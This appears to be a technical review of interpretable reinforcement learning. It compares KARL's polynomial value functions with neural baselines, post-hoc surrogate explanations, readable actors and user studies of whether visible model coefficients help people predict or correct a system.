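| Stochastic double well | SAKC finishes first, then SAC, with SKVI and LQR slightly behind |

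Between the versions, LQR went from last place in the fluid-flow ranking to nearly level with the best method, and SAC lost its lead to SAKC. The equations were the same, so the change must have come from the settings, the seeds or the code.

The most informative comparison for the value function itself is between SAKC and SAC. One of the SAC baselines is the four-network design that SAKC modifies, and in the revised version SAKC matches or beats that baseline on all four systems. But SAKC still relies on three neural networks, so this doesn't show that a polynomial could replace all the networks.

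### Why SKVI scores low

Part of SKVI's deficit probably comes from its random actions. If α is 1, they worsen its score by nearly 1,000 over a 2,000-step fluid-flow episode, which is most of the 1,222 gap between SKVI and SAC in the first version. In the revised version, SAKC starts with α at 0.2 and adjusts it during training.

The recorded trajectories fit this explanation. In the revised version, SKVI has a lower return than SAC even though it keeps the fluid flow in a compact region close to the target, while SAC's path is noisier and sometimes leaves the target. A typical random push, about 0.7, moves y by only 0.007 in one step, so it adds to the control cost without disturbing the flow much. Rozwood and colleagues don't discuss this. They attribute the compact path to a good match between the Koopman model and the flow's main patterns. Running SKVI again with the lowest-cost action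 in every state could separate the two effects.

On the Lorenz system, SKVI has difficulty staying on the target's side, and its return drops after about 30,000 steps. Random actions can't explain this result. Rozwood and colleagues attribute it to the tensor, which SKVI fits once from old data and doesn't update. That may be part of the cause, but the Lorenz equations don't change over time. If the coefficients also stay fixed during the test, the policy is the same before and after the drop, so the difference must come from the states that the later episodes reach.

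### Unequal preparation

SKVI and LQR do better than the actor-critic methods in the first 8,000 steps on the three nonlinear systems. The actor-critics don't update their policies until step 5,000, while SKVI has already used between 17,500 and 45,000 steps of random data to fit its tensor, depending on the system. For Lorenz it used 37,500, more than the 30,000 steps for which it led. If the plots leave these steps out, as SKVI's strong start suggests, most of its early advantage comes from data gathered beforehand rather than from better data efficiency.

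The tuning was also uneven. Rozwood and colleagues' 50-run search covered SKVI and SAKC, but they describe fixed learning rates for SAC. The best state dictionary order for SKVI was 2 on the linear system and the double well, 3 on Lorenz and 4 on the fluid flow. For SAKC it was 2 on the linear system and Lorenz, 3 on the fluid flow and 4 on the double well. SAC used one hidden layer of 256 units throughout, so it required no comparable choice for each system.

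### From three variables to a hundred

All of these systems have two or three state variables. A full dictionary grows quickly as state variables are added, and the Koopman tensor grows with the square of the dictionary's size. The table assumes a single control input, with action terms up to order 2.

| State variables | Order | Dictionary terms | Tensor entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 300 |
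| 8 | 2 | 45 | 6,075 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,151 | about 80 million |
| 100 | 3 | 176,851 | about 94 billion |

Reading the polynomial in the last row would take 49 hours at one second per coefficient. The tensor regression would fit weights for 530,553 products of state and action terms. It would need at least that many recorded steps to have a unique solution, but KARL's default is 30,000.

With three variables, the polynomial has ten parameters, while a value network with one hidden layer of 256 units has 1,281. Each new variable adds only 256 parameters to the network, so with 100 variables it has 26,113. The order-3 polynomial in 100 variables has almost seven times as many parameters.

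A designer can shorten the dictionary by leaving out products of different variables. With 100 variables and powers up to 3, that leaves 301 terms, but one variable's effect on the estimated value cannot depend on another variable. Sparse regression can also remove terms, but someone still has to list the candidates and a program has to compare them.

Coefficients are harder to interpret when the inputs are images. Many agents that play Atari video games receive four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. An order-2 dictionary would have about 398 million terms. Even a short selection of them would be hard to read, because the pixel in row 40, column 12 may show a ghost in one frame and a wall in the next, so its coefficient has no constant meaning. Text has the same problem, since the twelfth word of one sentence has no particular relation to the twelfth word of another.

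A neural network can compress the image into a few features for a polynomial to use. With 16 features, an order-2 dictionary has 153 terms, which would fit on a page. But these features, like other learned features, have no names. Rozwood and colleagues leave tests on Atari games and on simulated robots to future work.

### Explaining a neural value function afterwards

Shapley values can divide a value function's output among its variables whether the function is a polynomial or a neural network, because they need only the function's outputs. Beechey and others have applied them to value functions. The exact calculation considers every subset of the variables. There are 8 subsets for three variables, 65,536 for 16, and about 10³⁰ for 100, so with 100 variables programs have to estimate the result from a sample.

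In probing, a researcher records the activity of the network's hidden units in many states and trains a simple model to predict a concept from that activity. If the model predicts accurately on new states, the network contains information about the concept.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed AlphaZero for concepts that human players and conventional chess programs use, such as king safety. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with a neural network that estimates how good each position is.

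Researchers approximated AlphaZero's value estimates with a model that weights the difference between the two players' counts of each piece. As training went on, the weights approached the conventional piece values, in which a rook is worth about five pawns. Samuel's checkers program used a weighted sum of features to choose its moves, whereas these weights only describe, on average, a network that chooses moves by other means. They can't explain why AlphaZero gives up a knight in a particular position, because that is a mistake by piece count alone.

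A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. A network could represent king safety accurately without using it to compute the value. To test this, a researcher would have to change the hidden activity and see whether the value changes.

### Copying the policy

Much of the current work explains what the agent does instead of how it values states. In 2025, Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER, which uses Shapley values to produce a readable policy. According to *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), SILVER computes the Shapley values of the policy's output in many states and sorts them into one cluster per action. It then finds points halfway between two clusters, where the agent should be undecided, and fits a linear formula to the corresponding states.

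This works with two actions, since a point between the clusters for left and right has only one possible interpretation. With more actions, a point may lie near several clusters at once. Qian and Zhao solve this by checking which action the trained agent would take in each of these states. The game Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which give 36 pairs of clusters, so their method fits its models to 36 points.

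*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary points. It runs the trained agent for 1,000 episodes, records every state with the action taken, and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to all these pairs. Shapley values still help describe which features matter, but they no longer determine which states the surrogate learns from.

They tested three kinds of surrogate on agents trained with the neural algorithms PPO, DQN and A2C. DQN chooses the action with the highest output from a neural action-value function, so a surrogate that copies its policy also indirectly describes that function. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

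| Task | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar lander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar lander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |
| Lunar lander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

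The table omits A2C on the two Atari games because that agent took the same action in every state, which any surrogate can copy.

Linear regression fails because it treats the action's number as a quantity. In the lander task, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the evidence favors the left and right engines equally, the formula gives 2, which fires the main engine. Logistic regression avoids this by computing a separate score for each action.

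The decision trees look like the best result for the Atari games, but Qian and colleagues measured these returns with the full trees and printed versions cut down to three levels of questions. The printed questions also refer to features without names. One, for example, is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. In the lander task, the variables have physical names, so a reader can see that the first question in the tree for PPO is about vertical speed.

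### Exact reading and approximate explanation

SKVI's polynomial is the value function that the agent uses, so a reader who calculates the value of a state gets the same number as the program, apart from rounding. That number may be a bad estimate of future cost, as it is in the revised fluid-flow polynomial for states far from the target, but the error is then a fault in the agent. If a surrogate for a neural network gives an impossible value, the fault may be in the surrogate, and the reader has to check the network to find out.

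Surrogates can also fail to reproduce an agent's faults. For the DQN lander, the decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression agreed with the agent in 73% of states but earned 198.4% of its return. A copy that earns about twice the original's return must choose differently in states that matter, so someone who read the copy would miss some of the agent's worst mistakes. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one, which makes sense if the goal is a good controller. But understanding the original agent requires agreement, especially in states where a mistake greatly reduces the return.

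Different methods can also explain similar agents differently. For pole balancing with PPO, SILVER's formula gives the pole's angle and its rotation speed equal weight, while ReShap's gives the angle 6.5 times as much. The signs are also reversed, but only because the formulas code left and right differently. Qian and colleagues found that the two frameworks performed comparably. If both formulas describe the same agent, at least one misrepresents what the agent responds to.

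A surrogate for a value function can be very accurate and still mislead about actions. Suppose a network's cost-to-go for the fluid flow, with x and z at zero, is

V(y) = 100y² + sin(100y).

If y is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the surrogate 100y² explains 99.9% of the variance. A controller using the surrogate would not push at y = 0, since the flow is already at rest. But the ripple is steep there, so a controller that uses the network for its one-step lookahead would choose about u = −0.45, almost half the strongest push it would choose with 100y² anywhere in this range. Real networks may be smoother, but a reader can't tell from the surrogate's overall fit.

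### A readable policy with a neural critic

Many researchers make the actor readable and leave the critic neural, the opposite of SAKC. In PPO and similar algorithms, the critic only helps train the actor. Once training ends, the actor alone chooses every action, so a formula for the actor exactly describes what the agent will do.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Singh, Marouani and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to divide network traffic between a private link of 6 megabits per second and an Internet link of 15. The agent receives ten measurements of demand, delay, packet loss and utilisation. Every two seconds, it sets a target, *a*, between −1, which favours the Internet link, and 1, which favours the private one.

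Their actor is a Kolmogorov-Arnold network with a single layer, so it adds up one curve per measurement. After training, they replaced the important curves with simple functions. For the goal of giving users the data rate they asked for, the result is

a ≈ 1.3 − 0.2λ − (0.9Δλ + 1)²/3 − 0.4λᵢ + 3(10dᵢ + 0.6)²/32 − 0.94lᵢ.

Here λ is total demand as a share of capacity, and Δλ is its recent change. For the Internet link, λᵢ is the demand, dᵢ the delay in seconds and lᵢ the share of packets lost. With no traffic, a is about 1. Singh and colleagues explain that the agent favors the private link because the Internet link may carry other people's traffic. The agent sends new connections to the Internet link as total demand rises, and back to the private link as delay on the Internet link rises.

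Using the formula barely reduced performance. Singh and colleagues tested each policy on 100 simulated episodes and reported the average reward with its standard deviation.

| Policy | Reward for data rate | Reward for avoiding loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural actor | −6.28 ± 1.79 | −13.13 ± 3.49 |
| Single-layer Kolmogorov-Arnold actor | −6.27 ± 1.66 | −13.28 ± 3.13 |
| Formula extracted from that actor | −6.31 ± 1.65 | −13.56 ± 3.37 |

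The largest difference in the table, 0.43, is about the size of the sampling error for 100 independent episodes.

The negative coefficient on lᵢ, −0.94, is hard to explain because it makes the agent send more traffic to the Internet link when that link is losing packets. Singh and colleagues call the term negligible next to the load, since lᵢ stays below about 0.15. But the term is not always negligible, because an lᵢ of 0.15 shifts a by 0.14, compared with 0.26 from the total-demand term at its peak.

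They also extracted formulas from the ordinary neural policy, and loss had the same surprising effect there. They suggest that many connections slow down after a loss, so new ones can take the freed capacity before outside traffic does. They also say that surprising terms can point to flaws in the measurements.

The actor's formula doesn't show which explanation is right. The critic could provide evidence, because it estimates the long-run reward of states with high packet loss, but it is a neural network with two hidden layers and about 4,900 parameters. If it were a readable polynomial, a reader could at least see whether it assigns high or low value to such states. An operator also can't use the actor's formula as a warning signal, because it gives a traffic split and doesn't estimate long-run reward.

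### Sparse polynomial policies

The actor can also be a polynomial. *HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) compares its own neural algorithm with other methods, including a modified version of TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with two neural critics. The modified version replaces TD3's neural policy with a polynomial that has few terms.

The comparison uses two tasks. In one, the agent uses eight sensors and eight actuators to calm the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of flame fronts and thin films. In the other, it guides a particle to a target in a swirling flow. In both tasks, physical parameters change from episode to episode, and the agent receives them as inputs. The table shows the rewards during training.

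| Method | Chaotic equation | Swirling flow |
|---|---|---|
| HypeRL (neural) | −70.4 ± 6.2 | −34.2 ± 1.3 |
| HypEMBER (neural) | −82.9 ± 8.4 | −28.6 ± 5.5 |
| TD3 with a sparse polynomial policy | −186.4 ± 66.8 | −69.0 ± 2.2 |
| TD3 with a neural policy | −207.9 ± 48.5 | −76.5 ± 5.5 |

The polynomial did slightly better than the neural policy it replaced. But the best neural methods, which use one network to generate the weights of another from the state and the physical parameters, lost less than half as much reward as the polynomial. Comparing the polynomial only with standard TD3 would make it seem that readability doesn't reduce reward here.

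The formula did help explain one result. On the chaotic equation, the polynomial policy was barely affected when Botteghi and colleagues gave it wrong values for the physical parameter. They found that its coefficients on the parameter were close to zero, so the parameter had almost no effect on the policy's actions. This made the policy stable but suboptimal. With a neural policy, they would have needed further experiments to find the cause.

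The coefficients don't show why the learned policy doesn't use the parameter. The preference for few terms may have removed it, or the neural critics may have provided too weak a signal for the actor to learn to use it. The methods that adapt to the parameter performed well, which suggests that it was worth using, although they differ from TD3 in other ways.

### Build it readable or explain it later?

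Singh and colleagues argue for readable controllers on the grounds that outages are expensive and network operators are reluctant to trust critical equipment to a system whose failures they can't predict. They also expect readable models to be easier to test and debug. Rozwood and colleagues add that an expert can change a readable value function as well as inspect it.

Qian and colleagues argue for starting with a neural agent because directly readable methods often struggle with large states and many actions unless they give up performance. Deep networks can learn from raw images, and researchers can build a surrogate once the agent works. The Atari results support starting with a neural agent, since no polynomial in this literature plays Ms. Pac-Man from pixels. They give less support to relying on a surrogate afterward, because the surrogates depend on unnamed features and the successful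 trees are larger than the printed ones.

The choice therefore depends mostly on the number and kind of variables. When there are a few named measurements, as in the fluid flow or the load balancer, methods with a readable component have performed as well as standard neural baselines or only slightly worse, though specialised neural methods can still do far better, as they did on the chaotic equation. With images or hundreds of variables, the readable methods either don't apply or need a neural network to prepare their inputs.

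A surrogate can also replace the network as the controller. For the PPO lander, logistic regression kept 99.1% of the return with 36 coefficients, nine for each of the four actions. If the user flies the lander with that formula instead of the network, the formula describes the agent's policy exactly rather than approximately. To get a readable estimate of how good each state is, the user would still have to fit and check a separate value function for the new policy.

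## Does seeing the formula help people predict or correct an agent?

A readable formula might help someone predict what a system will output in a new situation, notice when that output is wrong, or correct the system's behavior. People use "interpretable" for all three abilities, but having one doesn't guarantee having another. A driver may know which route a navigation system will suggest and still not notice that a bridge on it has closed.

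With a reinforcement learning agent, it also matters whether the person wants to predict the value it assigns to a state or the action it takes. A person can calculate the value from SKVI's polynomial alone, but needs more information to predict the action.

The KARL papers report no user study. The evidence that people can use the coefficients is that Rozwood and colleagues shortened a polynomial themselves and lost little return. They had designed the algorithm and worked extensively with fluid-flow simulations, so this doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same. Related work also offers few direct comparisons, partly because few of the readable policies that Saulières reviews are equations.

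### A survey of 19 practitioners

In their 2024 paper on editable trees, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare four policies for the video game Pong. The policies were a set of polynomial equations, a long list of if-then rules, a set of nine weighted logic rules, and a short Python program. Respondents rated each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could tell how much each input mattered, whether they could follow how the policy chose an action, whether they trusted it, and whether they could easily correct it.

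The Python program scored highest on all four, followed by the weighted logic rules. The polynomial policy was rated low, but it was much more complicated than KARL's formulas. It computed intermediate features by squaring or cubing weighted sums of up to 24 numbers, which were the positions of the ball and both paddles over the last four observations. One such cube could have 2,925 terms when expanded, so the policy's low rating is weak evidence about how people would rate a polynomial with ten terms.

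The survey also measured respondents' opinions, not whether they could predict an action or find a fault. The questionnaire asked which policy was the most interpretable "in your opinion" and told respondents they didn't have to read the policies carefully. The winning program sometimes followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, yet it received the highest trust rating. Kohler and colleagues describe the study as limited and recommend a more diverse group that includes people outside machine learning.

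### Visible coefficients and apartment prices

Stronger evidence comes from older experiments outside reinforcement learning. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model.

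The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. In the two-feature version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price and each square foot added $1,000. The two versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model. The first two experiments also had a group with no model.

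In those two experiments, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw two coefficients guessed the model's predictions most accurately, while those who saw eight did worst, even compared with people who saw none. The researchers had predicted the first result but noticed the second only afterwards. Both results appeared in both experiments.

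To test whether people noticed the model's mistakes, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added the full amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The table shows how seeing the coefficients affected people's ability to correct this price.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
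|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | People corrected the price less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | People corrected the price less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | People corrected less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

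Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, because a message pointing out the combination removed the disadvantage.

Overriding the model didn't always help. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. On an unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, their changes improved on the model's prediction, but people without a model came closer to the true price. So people need to know which predictions to correct as well as how to correct them.

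The second experiment replicated the first with new participants, but all four experiments tested members of the public on the same kind of model. An engineer studying a familiar system may do better than these participants. The eight-feature model also had a negative coefficient on the total number of rooms, which may have confused people.

The coefficients did help the researchers, who saw that the model valued bathrooms too highly and used this to design apartments that would expose the mistake. Checking KARL's polynomials against symmetry and the position of the target is similar. Coefficients may therefore be more useful for inspecting a model before it goes into use than for judging one case after another.

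### Measuring readability without people

User studies are expensive, so some researchers measure properties of the policy instead. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for how hard it would be for a person to repeat the calculation, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for how hard it would be to read in full. The two can differ. A large decision tree is hard to read in full, but a person only has to follow one branch to find an action.

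The software used to run a policy can distort such measurements. In the 2024 paper's tests on Pong, a tree in a standard software library took about 204 microseconds to choose an action, while a tree written out as a Python program took about 10. The 2025 method therefore starts by rewriting every policy as a simple program that performs its operations one at a time.

Kohler and colleagues applied it to policies from a collection of about 40,000, including linear formulas, trees and small neural networks. Trees usually looked more readable than networks when judged by time, but some networks looked more readable when judged by size. The type of policy that best balanced readability and reward varied by task. It was a small neural network for the lunar lander and a tree for Pong.

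The number of state variables was the best predictor of both measures. Relatively readable policies solved Pong (20 variables) and a simulated running-robot task (17), but none solved Seaquest (180).

These measures don't capture whether a reader understands the variables. Renaming "vertical speed" to "feature 13" would make a program slightly smaller and no slower, but much harder to understand. Kohler and colleagues also didn't test the effect of removing terms from a formula, the main way to shorten a KARL polynomial.

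Other researchers limit the size of the policy. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a system that writes scheduling policies as programs with a maximum depth of 4. Deeper programs can perform better, but large ones are hard for people to understand. The paper also reports that a language model could identify which features mattered in a program's conditions, but this doesn't show that a person could. The 2024 paper on editable trees also questions such explanations, arguing that a language model that explains polynomial policies probably relies on what it already knows about the game.

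Qian and Zhao, and later Qian and colleagues, designed studies in which participants receive states from Atari games along with a readable policy, and work out by hand which action the agent would take. This directly tests prediction, but someone given the value of feature 13 can follow a rule about it without knowing what the feature represents.

Participants also watch pairs of gameplay clips and rate their trust in each agent from 1 to 5. These ratings may not match what people do. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they followed its predictions no more closely. Neither Atari task involves finding or correcting a fault.

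### From a short value function to an action

KARL's fluid-flow task shows why behaviour can be hard to predict even from a short value function. The first version's ten-term polynomial gives the state (1, 0, 1) a value of −78.6 and (−1, 0, 1) a value of −69.5. The true values are equal because the task is mirror-symmetric. But the controller's average push is about +0.41 in the first state and −0.39 in the second, so someone who knows only that the states are about equally bad can't tell which way it will push.

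To find the action, a reader also needs the penalty for each push and a model of where it leads, and must then compare the totals. The differences can be tiny. At (1, 0, 1), where the value is about −79, the best push improves the total by only about 0.17 over not pushing, so a reader who rounds each total to a whole number could easily miss it.

Evaluating the polynomial by hand for all 101 of SKVI's actions would take about 2,400 additions and multiplications, plus the work of predicting each next state. The approximate action formula based on the slope in y is much quicker. Its length depends on how many of the polynomial's terms contain y.

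| | Order 2 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in the value function | 10 | 35 |
| Operations to calculate one value | 24 | 139 |
| Terms in the action formula | 4 | 20 |
| Operations to calculate one action | 6 | 64 |

The operation counts are for a reader who calculates each term separately. At five seconds per operation, calculating one value takes two minutes with the ten-term polynomial and nearly twelve with the 35-term one. Calculating one action takes 30 seconds with the ten-term polynomial and more than five minutes with the 35-term one.

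Even the ten-term polynomial has nine coefficients besides the constant, one more than the apartment model that people found hardest to predict has. It also has squares and products, which that model didn't. The four-term action formula is closer in size to the two-feature model that people predicted well, so it would probably help people more in predicting the agent's behaviour.

The 35-term polynomial is harder to shorten safely. Near the target, its action is approximately 0.12x − 0.99y. At (0.71, 0.71, 1), on the uncontrolled cycle, this short formula predicts a push of −0.61, but the full 20-term formula gives −0.93. At the mirrored state (−0.71, −0.71, 1), the short formula predicts +0.61 and the full one gives +0.46. Most of the discrepancy comes from 46.61xy², a term that should be zero by symmetry. A reader who used only the short formula to make the policy understandable would miss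 this fault.

Randomness also limits how well anyone can predict a single action, because SKVI samples each one around an average. With α = 1, the push at (1, 0, 1) is positive only about 72% of the time, so even someone who understood the formula perfectly would often get the direction wrong.

### A user study for KARL

Researchers could adapt the apartment experiments to test these formulas with people. Every participant would work with the same SKVI agent, but some would see only its values, others the ten-term polynomial, and others the four-term action formula. All three groups would need the equations of motion and the cost function.

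To test prediction, the researchers could ask people what average push the program would apply in each of several states, then check their answers against the program's output. To test error detection, they could ask which states have implausible values. The ten-term polynomial already contains a suitable mistake, since it assigns z = 0.5 with no oscillation a better value than the target.

To test correction, researchers could ask participants to make the controller respond twice as strongly to y by changing one coefficient. Doubling the coefficient on y², 173.22, would do this, while doubling the largest coefficient, 267.93 on x², would barely change the action. Running each edited agent would then show whether participants understood what the coefficient does or had picked the largest number.

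The apartment results also suggest two changes to the display. Participants could estimate whether a state is better or worse than the target before seeing the formula, and the program could warn them when a state is far from the training data. Comparing groups with and without the warning would show whether the formula distracts people from unusual states, as the apartment model's coefficients seemed to do.
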